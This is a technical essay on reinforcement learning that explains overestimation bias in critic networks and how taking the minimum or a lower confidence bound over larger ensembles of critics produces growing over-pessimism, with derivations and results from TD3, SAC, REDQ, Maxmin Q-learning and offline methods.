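# Over-pessimism in large ensembles of value estimators

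## How value estimators are trained and why their errors need correcting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trying things and receiving numerical rewards. Many of its methods rely on learned estimates of how good each action is. These estimates contain errors, and overestimates do more harm than underestimates because an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick one it has overestimated. The usual remedy is to train several estimators and act on a cautious summary of their estimates, such as the lowest. This can lead to over-pessimism, a downward correction that is larger than the overestimation it should cancel or that steers the agent away from good actions. With some summaries, over-pessimism grows with the number of estimators.

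### Critics, actors and bootstrapped targets

At each step the agent observes a state $s$, such as the joint angles and speeds of a simulated robot, and chooses an action $a$, such as the torques at those joints. The environment returns a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi$. The agent seeks a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually discounted by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and is commonly 0.99. The action value, or Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy.

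The agent does not know these values, so it estimates them with a neural network called the critic. In a video game with a handful of joystick moves, the agent can compare the critic's estimates for all the moves and choose the move with the highest. But a torque can take any value in a range, so the agent cannot compare every option. Methods for such problems therefore add a second network, the actor, which is the policy, and train it to choose actions with high estimated values.

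The critic learns from stored experience. The agent saves each step $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay buffer, samples small batches from it, and computes for each sampled step a target:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\theta'}(s', a'), \qquad a' \text{ chosen by the actor in } s'.$$

Training then moves the critic's estimate $Q_\theta(s,a)$ slightly towards $y$. The target is "bootstrapped" because only $r$ comes from the environment. The rest is an estimate from the target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic with weights $\theta'$. Without this copy, the target would shift with every update to the critic, a problem Murphy (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*.

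The actor, with weights $\phi$, has a simpler objective:

$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\, Q_\theta(s, \pi_\phi(s)) \,\big].$$

This formula adjusts the policy to increase the critic's value estimate for the chosen action over the states in the buffer, without using the true value.

### Why the estimates run high

Take one state with two actions, both worth exactly 0. A critic estimates each with an independent error from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Neither estimate is biased. But the agent values the state by its better-looking action, and the larger of two numbers $X$ and $Y$ equals their average plus half the distance between them. So

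$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X,Y)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{X+Y}{2}\Big] + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y| = 0 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx +0.56$$

Suppose a state has two actions, both with a true value of 0, and the agent's estimates of them have independent standard normal errors. The larger estimate is then $1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56$ on average (here $\pi$ is the number), so the agent overestimates the state's value by that amount. This is overestimation bias, also called maximisation bias or the optimizer's curse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) plots the bias in this setting for larger sets of actions and finds that it rises with the number of actions. The paper also proves that the bias occurs even when the errors are not random or independent, as long as the true values are equal and the estimates are right on average across the actions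 but not all correct. For example, errors of +1 and −1 average to zero, but the maximum is still 1 too high.

Such a bias can lead an agent to choose the worse action. In an example from Murphy, moving right ends the episode with reward 0. Moving left leads to a second state with many actions, whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, so left is the worse choice. The classic algorithm Q-learning may still go left, because its target uses the highest estimate in the next state, and some of the many noisy estimates there come out positive.

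An actor never takes an explicit maximum, so it was not obvious that actor-critic methods shared the problem. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that they do. Gradient ascent changes the policy to increase the critic's estimates, which can move it toward actions that the critic overrates. The paper proves that this produces overestimation if the steps are small enough and the critic's estimates are not already too low. It also reports measurements from DDPG, a standard single-critic method, on two simulated walking robots. The critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was well above the returns that the policy went on to collect.

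Bootstrapping spreads the error to other states. The actor chooses the next action $a'$ in the target, so the target includes the critic's inflated value for that action. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an excess of 0.56 at $s'$ adds about 0.55 to the target for $s$, and the value of $s$ is used in the targets for the states that lead to it. The actor also keeps adjusting to the inflated values. In one experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues separated the effects of bootstrapping from those of the actor's learning. They trained critics with target networks that updated slowly, quickly or immediately. When they froze the policy, the estimates converged in every case. When they let the actor learn from the current estimates, fast-updating target networks made the estimates diverge wildly.

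Overestimation does harm when it is uneven, because bootstrapping then spreads false information about which states are better than others. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that if every value rose by the same amount, the ranking of actions would stay the same and the policy would be no worse. In Atari games where a single-critic agent's overestimation was extreme, they saw its scores drop as the overestimation began.

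### Several critics, three summaries, two places to use them

An ensemble is a set of $N$ critics that start from different random weights and train side by side, usually on the same data. Where they have learned the value of an action well they should roughly agree; where they are guessing, their guesses should differ. The standard deviation of their estimates for one state and action, $\sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i (Q_i - \mu)^2}$, is their disagreement. Three ways of boiling $N$ estimates down to one number are common:

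- the mean, $\mu = \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i Q_i$, which averages out independent noise but applies no deliberate caution;
- the minimum, $\min_i Q_i$;
- the lower confidence bound, $\mu - \beta\sigma$, where the pessimism weight $\beta$ sets how much to subtract for disagreement.

With only two critics, the minimum equals the lower confidence bound with $\beta = 1$, since both are the mean minus half the gap between the two values. That is why *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) can describe a minimum over two critics as a lower confidence bound. In larger ensembles, the two generally differ. For example, if three critics value an action at 10, 12 and 14, the mean is 12, the minimum is 10, and the lower confidence bound with $\beta = 1$ is about 10.4.

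Disagreement among critics is an imperfect measure of their error, because critics that learn from a shared buffer make correlated mistakes. A mistake common to all of them produces no disagreement. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (Werge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this correlation can make the effective ensemble smaller than the nominal one.

An algorithm has to summarise the critics' estimates in two places, and it can use a different summary in each. One summary goes into the bootstrapped target and determines what the critics learn. The other goes into the actor's objective and determines which actions the policy moves towards and, if the agent is still collecting data, which data it collects. Many descriptions of an algorithm as "pessimistic" don't specify which summary they mean, although pessimism has different consequences in each.

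### Clipped double Q-learning

The practice of taking a minimum grew out of Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010. It keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to select the action and the other to evaluate it. If their errors are independent, the evaluation is unbiased. Double DQN, the 2015 version for deep networks, avoids training a second critic by using the target network for evaluation. Fujimoto and colleagues found that this offered little improvement in actor-critic methods because the policy changes so slowly that the critic and the target network, its delayed copy, stay nearly identical. Two separately initialised critics did better but still overestimated, since they share a replay buffer and use each other's estimates in their learning targets.

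Their fix, clipped double Q-learning, takes the lower of the two:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta'_i}(s', a').$$

They conceded that this correction may underestimate values, but argued that underestimation is much less harmful than overestimation. An actor favors overvalued actions and so spreads their error, whereas the error in undervalued actions doesn't spread because the actor avoids them. This argument is sound but incomplete, because an actor that avoids an undervalued action also gathers no evidence that the action was good. That problem matters more as the correction gets larger.

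The resulting algorithm, TD3, uses the minimum in the target only. Its actor follows the first critic alone. SAC, or soft actor-critic, which appeared in the same year, uses the minimum in both places. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe it as a method that also pays the agent for acting randomly, through a term with weight $\alpha$:

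$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta'_i}(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'|s')\Big), \qquad \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta_i}(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi_\phi(a|s)\Big].$$

They reported that a single critic could learn even a hard humanoid task, and that the second critic mainly sped up learning. A later method, REDQ, introduced in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), trains ten critics. It uses the minimum of a random pair to compute the target and the mean of all ten to train the actor.

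The two-action example shows how much the placement matters. Suppose two critics have independent standard normal errors, both actions are worth 0, and the actor picks whichever action its own summary ranks higher. The expected error of the value that enters the target is then:

| Actor follows | Target uses | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| one critic | the same critic | +0.56 |
| mean of both | mean of both | +0.40 |
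| one critic | minimum of both (as in TD3) | −0.28 |
| mean of both | minimum of both | −0.17 |
| minimum of both | minimum of both (as in SAC) | −0.10 |

Using the minimum in both places gives the smallest error here because an actor that maximises the minimum picks actions where it happens to be high, which pushes the estimate partway back up. Real actors take small steps towards the maximum instead of reaching it outright, and real critics' errors are correlated, so the figures are only a guide to the direction of these effects, not their size. Even so, with two critics the minimum overcorrects slightly in every version.

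Even with two critics, taking the minimum does not always help. Whether a little overestimation matters depends on the task. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed the minimum from TD3 and kept everything else, the average return on a four-legged robot called Ant fell from 4,185 to 850, and on Hopper, a one-legged robot, from 3,305 to 1,837. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it rose slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793. The design of the network also matters. *FastTD3* (2025) reports that taking the minimum of the two critics generally works better than averaging them when the critics lack layer normalisation, a rescaling of a network's internal signals that keeps its outputs bounded, and recommends tuning the choice for each task. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) found that averaging worked better for fast variants of both TD3 and SAC.

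### Where the data come from and how often the agent reuses them

In online learning, the agent keeps collecting experience while it trains. If it overvalues an action, it will eventually try it, receive a lower reward than predicted, and correct the critic. In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset, such as logs from an older controller, so it can't test its estimates this way. The case for caution is therefore stronger offline, because if the actor drifts towards actions absent from the data, the critic can go on overvaluing them indefinitely.

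Online agents also differ in their update-to-data ratio, the number of training updates per step of experience collected. Standard SAC has a ratio of 1, while REDQ uses 20 to learn from fewer interactions. A high ratio reduces the time a robot must spend collecting data, but it also lets an error pass through many updates before new data can correct it. Chen and colleagues found that SAC with a ratio of 20 did poorly on Ant and Humanoid, the hardest tasks they tried, and that its critics' errors became large and uneven.

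### Measuring stability and performance

Caution is meant to make training more stable, but it may lower performance. Researchers assess stability in three ways. The crudest is to count collapsed runs, in which the agent ends up with about the same return as one that has learned nothing. For example, Werge and colleagues tested SAC-N, a version of SAC that uses the minimum of $N$ critics in both the critic targets and the policy update. With ten critics and an update-to-data ratio of 20, it finished with an average return of 1 on Ant, while REDQ reached 4,828. Counting collapsed runs does not identify the cause, because both runaway overestimation and excessive caution can lead to collapse.

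Another sign is how much results vary across random seeds, which are repeat runs that differ only in their starting weights and chance events. Papers typically run five or ten. On the task Hopper-stand, REDQ's return in the same comparison was 109 with a standard deviation of 268 over ten seeds. Returns can't fall below 0, so a spread that large means some runs went far better than others.

The most informative measure is the error in the value estimates. Chen and colleagues run the current policy for some episodes, record the discounted return that follows each state and action, and subtract it from the critics' average estimate. They divide the difference by the typical size of the return so results from early and late in training are comparable. The mean of these normalized differences shows whether the critics overestimate or underestimate on average. The standard deviation shows how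 much the error varies across states and actions. They argue that this variation matters just as much as the mean, because an error that is the same for every action doesn't change how the actions rank.

Performance is usually measured by final return, which is the undiscounted reward per episode at the end of training, and by the area under the learning curve, which sums the return over all of training. An overcautious agent can learn slowly and still reach the same final return as a faster one, in which case only the area under the curve will differ.

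Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks. MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and the goal in its standard tasks is to move a simulated body, such as Hopper, Ant or Humanoid, forward. The DeepMind Control Suite is a wider set of simulated control tasks, with returns on a common scale from 0 to 1,000. D4RL provides fixed datasets for offline learning, many of them recorded on MuJoCo tasks. Papers that use D4RL, such as *FAST-Q* (2025), report normalised scores, where 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert.

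## Why taking the minimum becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows

Suppose $N$ critics estimate the value of one action, and each is off by an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. No single critic is biased. Their minimum is, because it comes from whichever critic erred furthest downwards, and every extra critic is another chance of a large downward error. (Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the error distribution itself. The disagreement among a handful of critics tends to be somewhat smaller.)

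### The expected lowest of N errors

Measure errors in units of $\sigma$, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $x$, with density $\varphi(x)$. The lowest of $N$ errors exceeds $x$ only if all of them do, which has probability $[1-\Phi(x)]^N$. Differentiating gives the density of the minimum, and averaging over that density gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\min] = -c(N)\,\sigma, \qquad c(N) = -N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,[1-\Phi(x)]^{N-1}\,dx.$$

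*Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) generalizes this integral to a draw of any rank, and a computer can evaluate it numerically. The table compares the exact values with a common approximation and with the values for uniform errors of the same standard deviation.

| Critics $N$ | Expected minimum, normal errors | Approximation $-\sqrt{2\ln N}\,\sigma$ | Expected minimum, uniform errors |
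|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.56σ | −1.18σ | −0.58σ |
| 3 | −0.85σ | −1.48σ | −0.87σ |
| 5 | −1.16σ | −1.79σ | −1.15σ |
| 10 | −1.54σ | −2.15σ | −1.42σ |
| 20 | −1.87σ | −2.45σ | −1.57σ |
| 100 | −2.51σ | −3.03σ | −1.70σ |
| 500 | −3.04σ | −3.53σ | −1.73σ |

With normal errors, each added critic lowers the expected minimum by less than the one before. The second lowers it by 0.56σ and the tenth by 0.05σ. Going from 2 critics to 10 lowers it by 0.97σ, and lowering it by that much again takes about 100 critics in total.

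The penalty grows slowly because large normal errors are rare. The chance of an error below $-x\sigma$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-x^2/2}$, so about one critic in $N$ will be that low when $N e^{-x^2/2} \approx 1$. Solving for $x$ gives $x \approx \sqrt{2\ln N}$. This formula describes the growth correctly but overestimates the penalty in ensembles of the size people actually train, by 40% at ten critics.

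Better approximations exist. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random walks, gives the next term in the expansion, which lowers the ten-critic figure from 2.15 to 1.63. In *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (2024), Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues fitted a formula for practical use, $c(N) \approx (0.2069 \ln\ln N + 0.942)^4$, for $N$ from 2 to 100 million. It gives 1.54 for ten critics and only about 5.7 for 100 million.

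Slow growth is still growth without limit. An appendix to *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) has a short proof of the upper bound and cites a matching lower one. By symmetry, take the largest of $N$ errors $X_i$ instead of the smallest. For any $\delta > 0$, $e^{\delta \max X_i}$ is at most the sum of the $N$ terms $e^{\delta X_i}$, and each term has expected value $e^{\delta^2\sigma^2/2}$. The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, so

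$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i X_i] \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\delta} + \frac{\delta\sigma^2}{2} \;=\; \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N} \quad\text{when } \delta = \sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma.$$

This bound holds even if the errors are correlated, but the lower bound, $\sigma\sqrt{\ln N/(\pi\ln 2)}$, requires them to be independent. The lower bound is exact for two critics and grows without limit as $N$ increases. Critics that share a replay buffer make correlated errors, so their penalty is smaller than the table suggests.

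The penalty's unlimited growth also depends on the normal distribution's unbounded tails. A uniform error can't fall below $-1.73\sigma$, so the last column of the table levels off there. The two distributions give almost the same penalty with up to five critics but very different penalties with 100, and nobody knows which is closer to the errors of a neural network. Figures for ensembles of two to ten are therefore much more reliable than figures for hundreds.

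### Adding the maximum over actions

The minimum is only half of the target. The agent also prefers actions with high estimates, and this pushes the target up. Take a state with two actions that are equally good, and let $A$ and $B$ be the lowest of the $N$ errors for each. If the agent picks the action with the higher minimum, the error in the state's value is $\max(A,B)$. The larger and the smaller of two numbers add up to their sum, so

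$$\mathbb{E}\max(A,B) = \mathbb{E}A + \mathbb{E}B - \mathbb{E}\min(A,B).$$

The last term, $\min(A,B)$, is the lowest of $2N$ independent errors. The expected error is therefore $-2c(N)\sigma + c(2N)\sigma$. For ten critics, this is $-2(1.54)\sigma + 1.87\sigma = -1.21\sigma$.

| Critics $N$ | Expected error, two equally good actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.56σ |
| 2 | −0.10σ |
| 3 | −0.43σ |
| 5 | −0.79σ |
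| 10 | −1.21σ |
| 20 | −1.57σ |

Taking the minimum of two critics nearly cancels the overestimation, but taking the minimum of ten produces an underestimate more than twice as large as the original overestimate.

With two critics, the overestimation and the minimum's penalty nearly cancel, but this depends on the two actions being equally good. If one is better by $2\sigma$, the agent rarely mistakes the worse action for the better one, so a single critic overestimates by only 0.05σ. The minimum still subtracts its penalty, which makes the error about −0.54σ with two critics and −1.54σ with ten, the full penalty in the first table. An ensemble that takes the minimum is thus most pessimistic in states where the right choice is obvious. This wouldn't matter much if the agent only had to choose an action there, but the lowered value also enters the targets for earlier states.

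More actions work in the other direction. Overestimation rises with their number, so it takes more critics to cancel it.

### Maxmin Q-learning

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, turned this trade-off into an algorithm for problems with a short list of actions. The agent keeps $N$ estimators. At each step it computes the minimum of their estimates for every action and usually takes the action whose minimum is highest, with an occasional random choice. It stores the result, picks one estimator at random, draws a batch from the replay buffer and moves that estimator towards

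$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q_i(s',a').$$

Updating one estimator at a time trains the estimators on different samples, which keeps their errors closer to independent. With $N=1$, the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning.

They calculated the bias exactly for $K$ equally good actions whose errors are uniform between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Write $y$ for the share of that range lying above some value $x$. The lowest of $N$ errors exceeds $x$ with probability $y^N$, so the minima of all $K$ actions fall below $x$ with probability $(1-y^N)^K$. Integrating over the range gives the expected error in the target:

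$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = \gamma\tau\Big(1 - 2\int_0^1 (1-y^N)^K dy\Big) = \gamma\tau\Big(1 - 2\prod_{j=1}^{K}\frac{j}{j+1/N}\Big).$$

The table shows how the break-even point moves for some example values. Errors are in units of $\gamma\tau$, and the last row has 18 actions, the number of joystick moves in the full Atari set.

| Actions $K$ | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=3$ | $N=5$ | $N=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
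| 2 | +0.33 | −0.07 | −0.29 | −0.52 | −0.73 |
| 8 | +0.78 | +0.40 | +0.13 | −0.19 | −0.54 |
| 18 | +0.89 | +0.59 | +0.33 | −0.02 | −0.42 |

The error is close to zero with two estimators when there are two actions, and with five estimators when there are eighteen. As $N$ grows, the error falls toward $-\gamma\tau$ for any number of actions.

Uniform errors produce a relatively small penalty. For independent errors of any distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected minimum is at least $-(N-1)\sigma/\sqrt{2N-1}$, a standard result quoted by Lan and colleagues. This bound is $-2.06\sigma$ for ten estimators and $-7.0\sigma$ for a hundred, so it allows errors with heavier tails to produce much larger penalties than normal errors do.

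The size of the error can also depend on $N$. If the estimators split a fixed amount of data, each learns from less of it, and $\tau$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. Lan and colleagues derived this to study the variance of the minimum, which is still lower than that of a single estimator trained on all the data once $N$ reaches 8. But the growth in $\tau$ makes the bias worse. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the individual samples and $n$ the number of samples. With two equally good actions and $\gamma$ close to 1, the underestimate is $0.16\,s/\sqrt{n}$ for two estimators and $4.0\,s/\sqrt{n}$ for ten. If each of the ten had learned from all the data, the underestimate would be about $1.3\,s/\sqrt{n}$.

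In the formula, $\tau$ scales the bias without changing its sign, but this holds only when all the critics are equally accurate. Wang, Lin and Zhang (2023), in *Adaptive Ensemble Q-learning*, derived bounds for a mixture of better and worse critics. When some critics had errors within ±0.4 and the rest within ±0.5, the bounds guaranteed overestimation for a minimum over fewer than four critics and underestimation for a minimum over more than nine, and left the sign open in between. They also simulated a problem with two equally good actions, using five polynomials fitted to noisy data as critics. The bias was near zero with a minimum over three critics when the noise was small, and over four when it was large. Simpler calculations suggest using only two. Critics' errors change during training, so the right number may change too.

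A small experiment by Lan and colleagues shows that whether a negative bias hurts depends on the task. It uses the earlier left-or-right example, with eight noisy actions on the left and a reward of 0 on the right. When the noisy rewards averaged −0.1, making right the better choice, the negative bias helped. Every method found the best policy, and Maxmin found it faster with more estimators. When they averaged +0.1, making left the better choice, ordinary Q-learning was the fastest because its overestimates drew it towards the noisy state. Double Q-learning, which underestimates, settled on a worse policy. Maxmin moved towards the best policy at every ensemble size tested, from two to eight.

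A neural-network version of Maxmin matched or beat competing methods on seven small games, with $N$ tuned for each game between 2 and 9. Lan and colleagues compared ensemble sizes directly on two of these games, Pixelcopter and Asterix, and found that larger ensembles learned more slowly at first but finished with higher returns. This is evidence for larger ensembles, though it comes from games with few actions and no separate actor.

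Lan and colleagues also proved that Maxmin converges to the optimal values when the agent stores a separate value for every state-action pair and keeps trying every pair. The penalty is proportional to the errors, so it disappears as they do. There is no such guarantee with neural networks or with a fixed dataset that lacks some of the actions.

### REDQ and the choice of subset size

In Maxmin Q-learning one number does two jobs. Raising $N$ makes the estimates less noisy and also more pessimistic. Chen and colleagues separated the two with REDQ, which takes the minimum over a random subset of $M$ critics, normally two out of ten. After each step in the environment, it runs 20 rounds of critic updates. In each round it

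1. draws a batch from the replay buffer;
2. draws $M$ of the $N$ critics at random;
3. computes one target for each sampled step, using the lowest of the $M$ estimates;
4. moves all $N$ critics towards that target and updates their target networks.

After the last round it updates the actor once, to raise the mean of all $N$ critics.

The theory behind REDQ concerns a simplified version, with a finite list of actions and an explicit maximum in place of the actor. It compares the target with what the target would be if the critics were perfect. Let $L(a')$ be the lowest estimate that the $M$ drawn critics give for action $a'$ in the next state. The bias is then

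$$Z_{M,N} = \gamma \max_{a'} L(a') \;-\; \gamma \max_{a'} Q^\pi(s',a').$$

Each estimate equals the true value plus an error. The errors are independent and average zero, and for a given state and action they have the same distribution for every critic. They needn't be uniform or normal. Theorem 1 then has four parts:

1. For a fixed $M$, the expected bias $\mathbb{E}[Z_{M,N}]$ does not depend on $N$.
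2. With $M=1$, it is never negative.
3. Raising $M$ never raises it.
4. If the errors have an upper limit, some $M$ is large enough to make it negative, for every $N \ge M$.

The first part holds because any $M$ critics are statistically interchangeable with any other $M$, so a random subset gives the same expected result as the first $M$ critics, whatever the value of $N$. For the second part, $M=1$ means there is no minimum, and ordinary overestimation follows because the expected maximum of several estimates is at least the maximum of their expected values. The third part holds because adding a critic can't raise the minimum for any action, so it can't raise the maximum over actions either. Finally, as $M$ grows, each action's minimum falls towards the lowest value its estimates can take. That value is below the true one, so once the minima are close enough to it, even the action with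 the highest minimum is undervalued.

Independence is a doubtful assumption for REDQ's own critics, which train on the same batches towards the same targets. The first three parts of the theorem don't need it. The first requires only that the critics be interchangeable, the second requires only that their errors average zero, and the third is true of any numbers. The fourth part does need independence, because if all the critics made identical errors, the minimum over any number of them would equal a single critic's estimate, and no $M$ would make the bias negative.

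In a second theorem, Chen and colleagues proved that if the target averages the minimum over all subsets of size $M$, its variance shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, roughly in proportion to $M^2/N$. Since the bias depends on $M$, training more critics with $M$ fixed steadies the estimates without making them more pessimistic. This isn't possible in Maxmin or SAC-N, which tie $M$ to $N$.

This is only approximately true of the full algorithm, because its actor follows the mean of all $N$ critics, not the minimum of a pair. Averaging over more critics makes the actor less likely to pick an action because of a chance overestimate, so the minimum has less overestimation to cancel. With two equally good actions, independent normal errors and $M=2$, the expected error is $-0.56\sigma(1-1/\sqrt{N})$, which is −0.17σ with two critics and −0.39σ with ten. REDQ therefore becomes a little more pessimistic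 as the ensemble grows, but the expected error never falls below −0.56σ. Taking the minimum over all ten critics, with the same kind of actor, gives −1.36σ, and this keeps falling as critics are added.

### REDQ's experiments on Ant

Chen and colleagues tested both numbers on the four-legged Ant robot, with five random seeds per setting and 20 updates per step. They first held $M$ at 2 and trained ensembles of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 15 critics. Larger ensembles generally had a steadier average bias, less variation in bias across states and actions, and higher returns. Five critics were already much better than two. These results match the theorem's prediction and are good evidence that a large ensemble is not harmful in itself.

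They then varied $M$, including fractional values such as $M=1.5$, where each update used one critic or two with equal probability. The average bias fell as $M$ rose, and $M=2$ performed best overall, with a small underestimate for most of training. With larger $M$, the estimates became so low that the agent had trouble learning.

In the test closest to SAC-N, Chen and colleagues used the minimum over all critics in the target. They plotted this variant with three critics instead of ten because a larger number made the values diverge even further. With more than three critics, the bias became strongly negative and built up quickly across updates, and the networks became unstable. They noted that Maxmin had done well in games with a few discrete actions and suggested that the rapid build-up was a problem of continuous, high-dimensional actions.

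This early result doesn't establish three as a general limit, because the detailed comparison covers only one robot at one high update-to-data ratio. The variant also differed slightly from SAC-N, since it used the minimum only in the target and the actor followed the mean. Werge and colleagues later found that ten-critic SAC-N collapsed on the same robot, which is consistent with such a limit.

Two more variants help explain what the random pair does. One took the lower estimate from each of the 45 pairs of ten critics and averaged them. This is a weighted average in which the lowest of the ten estimates gets a weight of 9/45, the next lowest 8/45, and so on down to zero for the highest. The full minimum is much more pessimistic because it puts all the weight on the lowest estimate. On average this variant has the same target as REDQ, yet it did much worse on Ant and somewhat worse on Hopper.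 It was about level on Humanoid and slightly ahead on Walker2d, a two-legged walker. The other variant divided the ten critics into five fixed pairs and picked one pair at random for each update. It matched REDQ on Ant. Chen and colleagues suggested that the randomness may reduce overfitting or help exploration, so some of REDQ's success on Ant may come from noise in the targets rather than from its level of pessimism.

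### Taking the lowest k instead of a random subset

Some methods choose their subset by rank. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses a fixed dataset and an ensemble of $N$ dynamics models, which are networks that predict the next state. For each state and action, it computes the value that each model leads to, keeps the $k$ lowest, and uses their weighted average in the target. A model with value $q_i$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-q_i/\lambda}$, so a small $\lambda$ favours the most pessimistic models and a large one weights all $k$ almost equally.

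Their Theorem 3 shows that the value of a policy never falls as $k$ increases with $N$ fixed, and that its expected value never rises as $N$ increases with $k$ fixed. In REDQ, which uses random subsets, a larger subset makes the estimate more pessimistic, but a larger ensemble doesn't change the expected bias. Ensemble size matters in Theorem 3 because the $k$ lowest models are a more extreme selection when $N$ is larger. The five lowest of five models are all of them, so their average has no bias, but the five lowest of twenty are the bottom quarter, and with independent normal errors their average has a bias of −1.21σ.

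The proof follows the same logic. Raising $k$ by one adds a model whose value is at least as high as the average of those already included, so the average can't fall. When a new model joins the ensemble, either it isn't among the lowest $k$ and the average stays the same, or it replaces the highest of them and lowers the average. Lin and colleagues then show that these inequalities still hold for the values that repeated updates converge to. Their result therefore applies to the final values for a given policy, whereas REDQ's theorem covers a single update. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022), proved the same pattern for a rule that uses only the $k$-th lowest model.

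The 2026 theorem carries the inequalities through the updates only if $\lambda$ is at least as large as the biggest gap between the models' values. The proof that the updates converge requires a larger $\lambda$, more than 49.5 times that gap when $\gamma = 0.99$. A $\lambda$ that large makes the weights nearly equal. The experiments used $\lambda = 0.33$, which meets the first requirement only where the models' values differ by no more than 0.33.

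The scores still fit the direction the theorem predicts fairly well. The table lists the scores alongside the bias that a plain average of the lowest $k$ estimates would have if the errors were independent and normal. The datasets mix expert and mediocre behaviour.

| $N$, $k$ | Expected average of the lowest $k$ | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0 | 119.9 | 118.0 | 113.9 |
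| 6, 5 | −0.25σ | 118.7 | 113.9 | 110.1 |
| 10, 8 | −0.32σ | 119.4 | 115.0 | 111.2 |
| 8, 5 | −0.55σ | 118.1 | 114.7 | 112.2 |
| 10, 6 | −0.60σ | 116.8 | 113.5 | 109.7 |
| 12, 5 | −0.88σ | 112.6 | 108.2 | 106.4 |
| 10, 4 | −0.89σ | 112.8 | 110.6 | 95.5 |

The two most pessimistic settings scored worst on all three robots. Going from six models to eight raised the score slightly on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, so Lin and colleagues' description of performance as never rising with $N$ is not quite true. The theorem is about estimated values, not scores. Lower estimated values went with lower scores here, on data that included plenty of expert behaviour. On poorer datasets, Lin and colleagues found that a smaller $\lambda$, and hence more caution, tended to help.

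## How the weight in a lower confidence bound sets the penalty

With a minimum, the number of critics determines how pessimistic the estimate is. A lower confidence bound (LCB), $\mu - \beta s$, controls this separately through the pessimism weight $\beta$. From here on, $s$ is the critics' disagreement, which an algorithm can compute, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the distribution that their errors come from, which it can't observe. Many papers write both as $\sigma$.

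### The minimum as a lower confidence bound

The minimum of two critics is always the LCB with $\beta=1$. With more critics, the match holds only on average. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, the paper that introduced SAC-N and a variant called EDAC, described it with a standard approximation for normal errors:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_j Q_j\big] \approx m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma,$$

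where $m$ is the mean of the distribution. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability $p$ into the number that a standard normal draw stays below with probability $p$. The fraction falls short of 1 by roughly $0.6/N$, so the formula places the expected minimum at a depth that any one critic has about a $0.6/N$ chance of exceeding. The multiplier on $\sigma$ is 0.60 for two critics, 1.56 for ten and 3.03 for 500, close to the exact values of 0.56, 1.54 and 3.04. A minimum over more critics thus acts like an LCB with a larger weight. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) explains SAC-N's caution in the same way.

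The multiplier is not quite equivalent to $\beta$ because it applies to $\sigma$, while $\beta$ applies to $s$. In a small ensemble, $s$ tends to be smaller than $\sigma$, so the equivalent $\beta$ is larger than the formula suggests. For two critics, the formula gives 0.60, but the equivalent $\beta$ is 1.

An and colleagues also tested the idea on real networks by training SAC-N with ten critics on data from a mediocre HalfCheetah controller. They measured the penalty, the mean estimate minus the minimum, for random actions and for the controller's actions. The penalty was much larger for random actions, and its size closely followed the standard deviation of the estimates. Adding critics widened the gap between the two kinds of action. This is good evidence that the minimum works as a penalty on disagreement, though random actions are an easy test because most of them are far from anything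 in the data.

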